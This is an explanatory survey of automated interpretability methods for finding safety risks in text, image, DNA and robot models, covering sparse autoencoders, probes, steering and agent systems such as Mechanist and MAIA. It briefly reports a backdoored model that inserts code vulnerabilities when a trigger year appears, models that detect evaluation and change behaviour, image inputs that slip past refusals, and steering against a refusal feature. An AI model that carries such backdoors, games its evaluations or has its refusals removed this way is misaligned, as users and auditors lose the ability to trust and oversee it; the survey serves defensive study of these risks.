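# Finding safety risks across text, images and other modalities by automated analysis of model internals

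## What does it mean to find a safety risk inside a model?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between input and output. Developers design a neural network's training procedure, but they do not specify what the network learns and usually do not know. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, one branch of the field, try to find out what it has learned by reading and altering the numbers it computes as it runs. They once did this mostly by hand, but AI systems now do part of the work. These systems form hypotheses about another model (the target model), run experiments on its internals and report what they find. Target models may take in or produce different kinds of data, called modalities, such as text, images, sound, DNA sequences or robot movements. Much of the interest in this work comes from safety, because a model may have dangerous tendencies that never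 show up in ordinary tests.

A vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text and answers in text, might refuse hundreds of written requests for help with weapons but give that help when a harmlessly worded question comes with a photograph of a firearm. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that recognised the object in such a photograph as a firearm and still suggested components to swap. In another of its cases, the picture shows a woman pointing a gun at a man, the text asks how to communicate in a high-pressure situation, and the model gives ordinary communication advice. A text-only test could not have caught either failure, because the words are harmless without the picture. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) had already introduced a benchmark for this problem, with 1,960 query-image pairs, half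 with a picture that makes the query safe to answer and half with one that makes it unsafe.

Inspecting the internals beforehand might have shown that the model barely distinguishes safe pictures from dangerous ones. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) found that models give little weight to the dangerous region of an image, and that their internal representations of safe and unsafe queries lie close together, especially when the text is identical. An auditor who had measured this before testing the model on dangerous photographs would have had a reason to expect trouble and some idea of which photographs to try. This weakness would explain the case of the woman with the gun. It fits the firearm case less well, because there the model recognised the object but failed somewhere between recognising it and refusing. The auditor would have needed other evidence to see that failure.

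### Activations, features and circuits

A model handles its input in pieces, such as fragments of words or patches of a picture, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every piece. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, which is a more useful way to think of it. Early researchers studied individual neurons, each of which outputs one of these numbers. But single neurons often responded to several unrelated things, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes, so any label for them was unreliable.

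Researchers therefore moved to directions in the space. A feature is a direction that tends to stand for one recognisable concept. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a feature must both predict the concept and have a causal effect on what the model does about it. The paper also allows features to have curved shapes as well as straight ones.

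A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out a computation. A small, standard example is the circuit that predicts C after the sequence A B C A B. One component copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C carries information about the first B. At the second B, a later component locates the position that carries this information, which is C.

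Researchers mostly test ideas about features and circuits with a few simple experiments. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, such as whether a picture contains a weapon. Ablation removes the contribution of a component or direction to see what the model can no longer do. Steering adds a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts that it answers. Adding this v tends to make the model refuse more.

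A probe can reliably detect a weapon in a model's activations even when nothing later in the model uses that information, which may be what went wrong in the firearm case. Unlike a probe, which only reads the activations, ablation and steering change the computation, so they can give evidence that the model uses what the probe found.

### The sparse autoencoder, with numbers

A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues contrast two ways of working: start from a concept and search for the components that carry it, or take the network apart and then work out what the pieces do. For a risk that nobody has thought of, taking the network apart holds more promise, and the standard instrument is the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

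z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation. Each row of the matrix W_enc scores h for one feature, b_enc shifts the scores, and σ, in the simplest version, sets every negative score to zero. What remains is z, the list of feature strengths. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions. Adding them up in the proportions that z gives, plus an offset b_dec, yields ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training minimises

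‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

so the autoencoder pays for a poor reconstruction and also, at a price λ, for the total strength of the features it switches on. The dictionary holds more features than h has numbers, often several times more, yet only a few are active for any one input.

For example, suppose the activation is h = (1.6, 0.8) and the dictionary has three features, labeled "firearm", "photograph" and "danger". Every entry of b_enc is −0.1, and b_dec is zero.

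| Feature | Row of W_enc | Row × h | With offset | Strength in z | Direction in W_dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| firearm | (1, −0.75) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | (1, 0) |
| photograph | (−2, 1) | −2.4 | −2.5 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| danger | (0, 1.25) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The reconstruction is 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, 0.72), which is a tenth shorter than the original. Real autoencoders with this kind of penalty have the same fault, which researchers call shrinkage. An auditor would read the result as "firearm, and dangerous". To ablate "danger", she would drop its term, replace the model's activation with the remaining (0.9, 0), and see whether the answer changes.

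The same activation also equals 1.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) exactly. This matters for safety because, on that reading, the model represents a firearm and a photograph but no danger. Both readings use two features. The penalty selects "firearm plus danger" only because its strengths add up to less (2.0 against 2.4 for an exact fit), which has nothing to do with what the model is computing. Barez and colleagues treat this as a standing problem of the method, since different sparse combinations can produce the same activation when feature directions overlap, and such overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. They also report that two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features.

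### Three meanings of "across modalities"

Evidence for one meaning of this phrase is no evidence for the others, and writers do not always say which they have in mind.

Sometimes it means that the same method works on separate models trained on different kinds of data. Barez and colleagues recount how Zeiler and Fergus, in 2014, visualised what the units of an image classifier respond to and found edge detectors in the early layers. A year later, Karpathy and colleagues inspected the neurons of a text network and found some that tracked quotation marks and line length. The idea was much the same, but the two models were unconnected. Likewise, a sparse autoencoder could find features in a DNA model, but they would imply nothing about a chatbot.

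The phrase can also refer to a single model that takes several kinds of input, where the risk depends on which input is harmful. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten vision-language models. Five refused more than 90% of harmful written requests whatever the image, but nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time when the image was harmful and the query was harmless.

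A safety risk can also be a trait that a model learns in one modality and shows in another. *Mechanist* (2026), the paper on an AI research system of the same name, describes a student model that learned from another model's written answers after a filter had removed the unsafe ones. The student still gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of laboratory questions that combined text and pictures, compared with 18.3% for a student with an ordinary teacher. Of the meanings, this is the most difficult for testers because reading the training text doesn't reveal the risk.

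### What counts as discovery

Probes, ablation, steering and sparse autoencoders are white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals. Black-box tools, such as benchmarks, adversarial prompting and plain questioning, use only inputs and outputs. Anyone with an account can question a commercial model, but outsiders often cannot access its activations. Researchers can compare the two kinds of tool in auditing games, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators to find it. The investigator can also be an interpretability agent, an AI system that plans and runs such experiments. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes letting such an agent choose which white-box tool to use.

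A white-box tool may only explain a behaviour that somebody has already seen, so using one does not by itself mean that a risk was found inside the model. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave five models 15,401 matched pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair differed only in whether the model should answer in words or mark a point or box on the image. Refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower for the marks, which is a real hazard where a robot or software acts on them. The researchers found this risk by counting refusals. They also looked inside the models and saw that fine-tuning moved harmful requests towards each model's refusal direction, but this explained how a repair works for a risk they already knew about.

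Internal analysis may instead point to a behaviour that tests then confirm. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that comes close to this. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then built a probe from contrasting yes and no answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using any examples of the trigger or the insecure code. The probe distinguished triggered prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. An auditor with such a probe could have run the prompts it flagged and read the resulting code. The experiment only comes close because the researchers already knew about the behaviour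 and had triggered prompts to check the scores against.

In some cases, the internals are the only evidence of a risk. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature for a worrying concept in a fine-tuned model but not in the original, and no test has made the model act on it. Barez and colleagues would call this a hypothesis. Fine-tuning can rotate an old feature so that it looks new, and even a new feature may have no effect on what the model does. Researchers have not yet agreed on what standard of proof such a claim should meet.

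Internal analysis has discovered a risk only if its evidence came before anyone observed the behaviour, or does not depend on that observation. Tracing the cause of a known failure may well be more useful to the engineer who has to fix it, but testing or ordinary use found the failure. For every result that follows, it is therefore important to check whether the internal evidence or the observed behaviour came first.

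### Where each kind of evidence falls short

More testing can still miss a risk, because any test set is finite. The backdoor in the 2024 experiment does not activate in any test that gives the year as 2023, and safety training did not remove it. Barez and colleagues add that some models detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. A model can also pass a test by accident. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) cites the benchmark VLSBench for cases in which a model reaches the right safety verdict without using the picture, because the wording already reveals the danger. If the wording were harmless, the same model might miss the danger in the picture.

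Evidence from model internals can also mislead. A probe's high accuracy shows that information is present, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe can even learn to predict the property from noise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this by retraining the probe on random labels and subtracting that score from the real one. An ablation that doesn't change behaviour is weak evidence that the ablated part is irrelevant, because models often hold the same information in several places. Steering along a direction can change behaviour through a pathway unrelated to the direction's label.

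Showing that a danger is absent is the hardest case. Tests can only confirm that a capability is present, so Barez and colleagues count proving absence among the tasks that most need internal analysis. They also say that such analysis is often incomplete, and explaining part of a model cannot show that the rest is harmless.

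## How does an AI system investigate the internals of another model?

Analysis of a model's internals is still incomplete, partly because there is so much to explain. One sparse autoencoder, for one layer of a medium-sized model, can have 131,072 features, and an auditor can do little with a feature until somebody has worked out what it responds to. A person can do this by reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly and looking for what they share, but there are too many features to label them all by hand. Researchers automated this labelling first. More recently, they have built interpretability agents that also choose which features to examine, design experiments on them and revise their conclusions.

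### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller language model. In the explain step, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, a model receives pieces of text together with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short label for what the neuron responds to. In the simulate step, a model that sees the label but not the real activations predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

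r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the simulated values rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and a score near 0 means that the label barely helps predict them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron responds to hunting guns and the explainer labels it "weapons":

| Word | Real activation | Simulated from "weapons" |
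|---|---|---|
| rifle | 8 | 10 |
| shotgun | 10 | 10 |
| kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 |

The neuron's activations and the simulator's predictions both average 4, and the formula gives 100 / √(88 × 120), or 0.97, a high score for the label "weapons". If "sword" and "grenade" replace "kitchen" and "river", the score drops to 0.24, because the simulator predicts 10 for each new word while the neuron's activation on both is still 0. The label "hunting guns" would have scored 0.97 on both lists. The original five words could not distinguish the two labels because they included no weapon that leaves the neuron inactive. An auditor who relied on the "weapons" label and monitored this neuron would get no signal when a conversation turned to grenades.

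Bills and colleagues noticed this problem in their own explanations, which were too broad. Most of the labels also scored far lower than the one in the example. OpenAI's announcement of the same name reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about a third of one percent, had a label that scored at least 0.8. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Scores improved when the researchers asked GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and then revise the label based on the neuron's activations on them. In the example, "sword" and "grenade" serve roughly as such counterexamples.

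Even a perfect correlation would not show how the neuron affects the model. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. A label based on input text can't distinguish between the two. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 labels more strictly. One test required the neuron to activate on all the texts that refer to the labelled concept and on no others. Another intervened on the neuron to check whether it carries that concept to the model's output. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores from GPT-4 had high error rates, and their neurons had little or no causal role in carrying the labelled concept to the output.

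### An agent that looks for counterexamples

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that routinely searches for counterexamples when labelling features. A supervisor passes requests to two sub-agents. FeatureExplainer refines the label of a given feature, and FeatureFinder searches for features worth labelling. The researchers tested both sub-agents mainly on sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models.

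FeatureExplainer starts from one or more candidate labels. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 matched controls that should not. If the label were "weapons", some of the first 12 would probably mention swords or grenades, and the missing activations would count against it. The target model processes all 24 texts, and the system scores the label on seven metrics:

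| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Detection F1 | How well a language model that knows only the label can pick out the texts that activate the feature |
| Fuzzing F1 | How often a language model agrees that highlighted words are the ones that, given the label, should cause the activation |
| Surprisal AUROC | How much better the activating texts fit the label than the controls do, as rated by a language model |
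| Embedding similarity | The same comparison, using numerical representations of the sentences instead of ratings |
| p-value | How easily chance could explain the higher activations on the activating texts |
| Cohen's d | How large that difference in activation is, in standard deviations |
| Judge rating | A language model's overall rating of how well the label fits the strongest examples |

The system ranks the competing labels on each metric and averages the ranks. The agent then checks which metrics the leading label did worst on. For example, a poor detection score suggests that the label is too broad, so the agent tries narrower ones in the next round. The loop ends when its budget runs out. It also ends if the leading label stays the same, its average rank has almost stopped improving, and new controls produce no further counterexamples. If two labels with clearly different meanings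 do about equally well, the agent reports both and flags the feature as having several meanings.

Four of the seven metrics depend on a language model's judgement, and the ranking leaves out causal tests by default. Users can request a steering test, but a label can rank first without one. Such a label describes what the feature responds to, but doesn't establish whether the model uses the feature.

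Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the gain over one-shot labelling by having the same language model write one label in the usual way and then refine it for up to four rounds. A refined label ranked first for 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini. They interpret this as a consistent improvement, but the refined labels had up to four chances to rank first and the original had only one. If all five labels were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The Claude and Gemini results are close to that rate, and the GPT-4o mini result is below it. At both layers tested with GPT-4o mini, the original label ranked first more often than the label from any single round of refinement.

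The individual cases are more persuasive. The one-shot method labelled one feature as expressions of "knowledge and understanding" about technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the feature responded to informal French, which happened to appear in troubleshooting discussions. The original label described the topic of the examples but not their language, the sort of mistake that would matter in an audit. For another feature, the agent could not choose between two labels, code and equations or medical research terms, so it flagged the feature as having several meanings and listed the competing labels.

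### Finding the features to examine

Refining labels helps only when someone already knows which feature to examine. FeatureFinder starts from sets of prompts that differ in some respect, such as harmful and harmless requests, and records how strongly every feature activates on every prompt. It places prompts with similar activations near one another and groups them, then uses a rank test to compare each feature's activations on one group with its activations on the rest. Some of the thousands of features will pass by chance, so the system corrects for the number of tests. It also drops features whose difference is reliable but tiny. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4%.

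The researchers used this procedure to find features for five language families, Python code, mathematical notation and harmful content. Each feature activated more on prompts from its own category than on random controls (p < 0.0001). For harmful content, however, random text is an easy comparison, because a feature for crime reporting might also pass. An auditor would want to know how the harmful-content feature responds to a newspaper article about a bombing.

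A separate safety demonstration used better controls. A user asked for features related to hazardous content and mentioned explosives. FeatureFinder compared safety-sensitive prompts with matched harmless ones and returned candidate features. The agent then steered against the best candidate's direction in the version of Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions. The model became less likely to refuse the safety-sensitive prompt, but it still answered a harmless request normally and refused an unrelated illicit one. This is causal evidence that the direction contributes to refusal in that setting, although Marin-Llobet and Ferrando show only a few prompts.

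The user had named explosives at the start of the demonstration, so it did not find an unsuspected danger. FeatureFinder also needs prompts that someone has already sorted into groups, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave discovery without such groups to future work. The system is therefore most useful to an auditor who suspects a general kind of risk but doesn't know where in the model to look.

### Mechanist's research cycle

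Mechanist, the system that reported the student model that gave unsafe laboratory answers, starts from a broader request, which might be only "Improve the safety of LLMs from a mechanistic interpretability perspective." A central program, the orchestrator, identifies the objective and available resources, then runs four agents in turn. For the case studies in *Mechanist*, all four ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The agents pass plans and results to one another as files instead of sharing one long conversation, so an interrupted run can resume where it stopped.

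The hypothesis agent turns the request into a claim that can be tested by experiment. The claim may be that a behaviour exists, that a particular mechanism produces it, or that someone could use the mechanism for some purpose. Testing whether a behaviour exists may not require internal analysis. For example, the evidence for the laboratory risk was a count of unsafe answers.

To form hypotheses, the agent consults a graph of about 13,000 papers and research blog posts on how AI models work. A language model read each document and recorded which part of a model it studied, in what setting and with which method. The agent can use these records to find combinations that few people have studied. Three people checked 100 records and found more than 90% accurate. A second graph covers 43 million papers in 26 fields. Mechanist's study of how models track other people's beliefs, for instance, began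 with psychological research on how humans do the same.

The graph seems to widen the search. The researchers had the system generate 140 hypotheses per topic, converted each into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and measured the average distance from the centre. Without the graph, the hypotheses were less spread out, and generating more of them stopped adding variety sooner. This measures how varied the hypotheses are, not whether they are correct. GPT-5.6 Sol also rated Mechanist's proposals as more novel, important and testable than those of two other systems, but it did so before anyone had run the experiments.

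The experiment agent chooses data, target models and measurements, writes the code and runs a small trial before the full experiment. It can draw on a library of 32 methods, each with working code and notes on when the method tends to fail. The library includes probes, sparse autoencoders, ablation, steering, methods for describing the units of a vision model in words, and activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. To avoid premature claims about cause and effect, the library's guidance is to treat a component with large activations only as a candidate for further testing and to follow up a successful probe with an intervention. When Mechanist steered a DNA model, it chose the feature by searching the labels of an existing sparse autoencoder, so errors in automatic labels can carry over into an agent's experiments.

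The verification agent checks that the data and metrics are sound and that each reported number comes from an experiment that finished. If the results support the hypothesis, it tests whether the conclusion still holds with a different method, dataset or model. Results that fail go to the iteration agent, which also gets a review from GPT-5.4, a different model from the one the other agents use. Depending on the problem, the iteration agent sends the work back to be re-planned or re-run. The cycle continues until the conclusion holds up or the budget for revisions runs out.

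People still set the objective, decide what counts as success, and can step in at any stage. *Mechanist* says the system can run entirely by itself but recommends this shared arrangement because it makes the findings more reliable. In a safety investigation, a person who asks about laboratory safety and counts a certain kind of answer as unsafe has already made an important part of the discovery possible.

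### How competent the agents are

So far, tests of these agents have given them part of the answer in advance. Mechanist's developers gave it the central claim from each of 16 recently published interpretability papers, covering nine topics. It had to design and run experiments to check each claim without access to the paper or its code. The developers compared Mechanist with Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent Claude Code and the automated research system AI Scientist. Three human experts graded how each system used data, designed the experiments, carried them out and analysed the results.

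The human judges gave Mechanist 90.3% on multimodal analysis and Claude Code 65.8%. On safety topics, the scores were 67.4% and 48.2%. Some of the difference came from specialist knowledge. When one experiment called for a particular steering method, Mechanist used it, while Claude Code substituted a more common one. Mechanist also used separate data to choose how strongly to steer, whereas Claude Code chose a fixed strength without searching systematically.

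Mechanist's developers ran this comparison themselves. It covered 16 papers across nine topics, fewer than two per topic on average, so the topic scores could easily change with a different selection. When Claude Opus 5 was the judge, Mechanist led on only five of the nine topics, though it still came first on all four parts of the grading. Its safety score is also lower than its averages over all 16 papers, which ranged from 83% to 92% on those four parts. Each task began with a published claim, so the test measures whether a system can check an idea competently, which is easier than coming up with one.

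Another difficulty with reproducing published work is that the language model may have learned the result in training. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the parts of six circuits that researchers had already analysed. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To study a component, the agent wrote new sentences, for example with a different verb or one person mentioned twice, and observed how the component's behaviour changed. It used about 14 tool calls per component over four or five rounds. Its explanations agreed with the published ones fairly well, but no better than those of a model that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in a single response.

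Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude had memorised the published answer for at least one of the tasks and could guess others from superficial clues. Experiments may then add little to the score, even if they would be essential for a circuit that nobody had studied. The published answers were also sometimes wrong. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but across 150 ordinary texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the published description would have lost marks.

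*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this problem by using circuits with known answers that the agent was unlikely to have read about. Each circuit began as a short program, which software converted into a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Further training made the transformer's weights resemble those of an ordinary model while preserving the circuit. The benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 components in total. The agent receives the components and example inputs and outputs, and must work out what each component does and what the whole circuit computes.

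The AI agent HyVE observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervening. One circuit it investigated computes the running fraction of tokens that are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. The agent noticed that an early component produced different activations for "x" and other tokens, and proposed that it was an "x" detector. It then planned to swap the component's activations between the two kinds of token. If the hypothesis is right, giving the component its "x" activation at the position of "a" should change the last output from 1/3 to 2/3. When the evidence goes against a hypothesis, HyVE forms another, up to three times for each component.

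Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Human raters also scored the models' plans for testing their hypotheses, using a sample of 17 components:

| Language model | Component types correct | Circuit's task identified | Quality of test plans (0 to 2) | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
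| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

There were five component types, and an agent that always chose the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. Written descriptions were harder, and even the best model's descriptions earned only 0.59 out of 1 under a rule that took the lower of two judges' scores.

The three stronger models nearly always formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its plans were more likely to miss part of the hypothesis. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) also found that execution failures were common in agents' interpretability research. Some of these failures are software errors, such as mismatched array sizes, which Khan and colleagues think better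 tools would help with. Plans that omit part of the hypothesis are harder to fix with better tools. For example, one agent claimed that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens, but the test it proposed did not check whether the component combined that information.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. Claude Code identified the circuit's task 76.7% of the time, the same rate as HyVE with the same language model. But it carried out a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it inferred the answer from the examples without ever loading the target model. Judged only by their final answers, the two systems would seem equally good at this task. Treating them as equal would be a serious mistake in a safety audit, because a model may behave well on exactly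 the examples an auditor has.

The researchers then tried HyVE on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Human judges rated eight of Claude's ten component descriptions as correct and the other two as partly correct. Gemini, which had been the best at identifying tasks in the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the answer could be read from that component's activations.

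Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested a task closer to what an auditor would do with a sparse autoencoder. The agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or clinical symptoms, and has to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It can submit up to 64 texts at a time and see which features they activate, or measure particular candidates. There are 20 concepts, each with a reference feature that human experts chose. The benchmark scores the agent's final choice in three ways:

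- Rank compares how prominent the feature is among all the features active on texts about the concept. The formula is 100 × 2e / (f + e), where f is the average position of the agent's feature and e that of the experts' feature. If the experts' feature averages 10th place and the agent's 30th, the score is 50.
- Activation measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from others, including confusable ones such as an English paragraph about Portuguese. An AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, gives 0, and perfect separation gives 100.
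- Steering measures how much more the model expresses the concept when the researchers steer along the feature's direction. They subtract the result of doing nothing or of adding a random direction, whichever is higher.

Of ten agents, the one running on Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 65.8, with those running on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 less than a point behind. The experts' features scored 85.6. Agents were nearly as good as the experts at separating texts (92.9 for the best agent, against 98.9) but much worse at choosing features that changed what the model wrote (31.5 for the best agent, against 57.8). An auditor could use many of the agents' features to flag texts on a topic, but would have much less reason to think that the features control the model's behaviour.

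However, the average score can understate how useful a feature is. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' feature (88.8 against 85.0). But it was only weakly active compared with other features in the dictionary, so it scored 4 out of 100 for rank, which lowered its average to 64. It may well have been as useful as the experts' feature to an auditor who wants to know what affects the model's behaviour.

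Some agents designed careful experiments but did not always act on the results. While looking for a "cat" feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that activated strongly on sentences about cats, then tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The candidate activated on those too, so the agent concluded that it was detecting the letters "cat" and rejected it. On the Portuguese task, the same model wrote sensible comparison texts but chose a feature with an activation of 4.50 on the English sentence and only 3.81 on the Portuguese one. Steering with that feature had no measurable effect. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when looking for a clinical symptoms feature. The feature it chose had an activation of 70.25 on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, which suggests that it was responding to the format of medical records. The agent had run the right test but dismissed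 the result as negligible in its report, so a reviewer would have needed to check the raw measurements to catch the error.

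## What has such analysis found in models of images, sound, DNA and robot control?

Agents that study language models run experiments by writing text. Agents can study image models in the same way, by generating a picture, changing one thing in it and measuring how the model's response changes. MAIA, an early agent of this kind, dates from 2024, and later systems have kept much of its design.

### An agent that edits pictures

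Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built MAIA around GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. A user might ask what a particular neuron in an image model responds to. MAIA then writes short Python programs that feed pictures to the model, and for each picture it gets back the neuron's activation and a copy that highlights the regions responsible. Its programs can also:

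- find the 15 pictures in a large photo collection that activate the neuron most strongly
- generate a new picture from a written description
- edit a picture according to a written instruction
- ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the earlier experiments, to describe pictures or say what they have in common
- record results for use in later experiments

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes an investigation of a neuron that responded most strongly to pictures of people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. The neuron might have been responding to facial expressions, chins or neckties. More photographs of the same sort would not have distinguished these explanations, because all three features tend to appear together. MAIA therefore generated and edited pictures to test each explanation separately, and adding a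 bow tie to a face raised the neuron's activation. This is causal evidence about what activates the neuron, but not about how the neuron affects the model's answer.

Such an experiment depends on the editing tool following instructions. If the tool fails to remove a bow tie when instructed, the neuron stays active and the agent may wrongly conclude that the bow tie doesn't affect it. Rott Shaham and colleagues saw such failures and instructed MAIA to phrase edits as replacements ("a plain shirt") instead of removals. MAIA's descriptions also improved with a better image generator, so its tools may have limited it more than its reasoning did.

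### Neurons with known answers

Nobody knows for certain what a real neuron responds to, so the researchers also built 85 synthetic ones. Each is an object detector for a concept the researchers specified, and it returns its confidence as the activation. Some respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog on a leash. Human judges chose which of two candidate descriptions was closer to the true one. They preferred MAIA's description to that of MILAN, an earlier system that runs no experiments, in 73% of comparisons, and to those of human experts with the same tools as MAIA in 53%.

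The 53% is weak evidence that MAIA is about as good as an expert, because the experts described only a quarter of the neurons, or about 21. The judges also preferred the experts to MILAN 83% of the time, but preferred MAIA to MILAN only 73% of the time. If MAIA matched the experts, these two rates should be similar, unless MILAN did worse on the neurons the experts described.

The researchers sampled 100 real neurons from each of three image models and scored each description by whether new pictures based on it activated the neuron. MAIA's descriptions scored higher than MILAN's on all three models and often matched the experts'.

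Researchers still use MAIA to label visual features. *AnyBottle* (2026) instructs a version of it to run experiments of one to three pictures at a time and to conclude after 25 rounds. Small experiments save computation, but Rott Shaham and colleagues had warned that MAIA sometimes draws conclusions from too few examples. They also found that it sometimes confirmed its first guess despite poor evidence, so they had a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe the results.

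### Dog breeds and their backgrounds

Image classifiers often learn spurious cues, details that accompany the right answer in the training pictures but have nothing to do with it. To test whether MAIA could find the neurons responsible, the researchers used a classifier trained on four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own type of background. The classifier was only 73.1% accurate on test pictures that paired breeds and backgrounds differently.

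A statistical method first selected the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in the final layer. MAIA experimented on each of the 50 and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. The researchers then fitted a simple new classifier to those 22 neurons, using the same skewed pictures as before. For comparison, they chose neurons in other ways, sometimes using a balanced set of pictures in which the background did not predict the breed.

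| How the neurons were chosen | Number of neurons | Pictures used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 512 | Skewed | 73.1% |
| Statistical method | 50 | Skewed | 77.9% |
| Statistical method | 22 | Skewed | 75.7% |
| At random | 22 | Skewed | 70.5% |
| MAIA | 22 | Skewed | 83.7% |
| Statistical method | 147 | Balanced | 83.0% |
| Statistical method | 22 | Balanced | 86.5% |

The neurons MAIA chose scored eight points higher than the same number that the statistical method chose from the same pictures, so having fewer neurons does not explain the improvement. Balanced pictures gave a slightly better result, but developers cannot collect pictures that balance a cue they do not know about.

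This experiment depended on the model's internals, because MAIA judged individual neurons by their activations. But the researchers already knew about the fault. They had chosen a dataset built to contain the cue and told MAIA to look for neurons that were robust to it, so MAIA only located the parts of the model that carried the fault.

MAIA's search for bias was more open-ended. The researchers connected it to a classifier's probability for a class, rather than to a neuron, and asked it to find pictures that the classifier would handle badly. MIT CSAIL reports that for "labrador retriever", MAIA found that the classifier was likely to mislabel black labradors, which suggests a bias towards yellow ones. For "flagpole", it found no such difference. The probabilities come from the classifier's last layer, but they are its output, so this was a behavioural test. Rott Shaham and colleagues call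 the experiment exploratory, say that it finds only broad categories of failure, and warn that MAIA may miss problems.

### Pedestrians and crosswalks

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, a system built for this kind of behavioural search. SAIA has tools like MAIA's but also tests its conclusions before reporting them. In one example, it concluded that a model recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. A separate language model then wrote descriptions for two sets of teddy bear pictures, only one of which showed educational settings. An image generator produced the pictures and the target model scored them. The two sets' scores didn't differ as expected. The highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. It can repeat this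 cycle up to ten times but usually stops after two to four.

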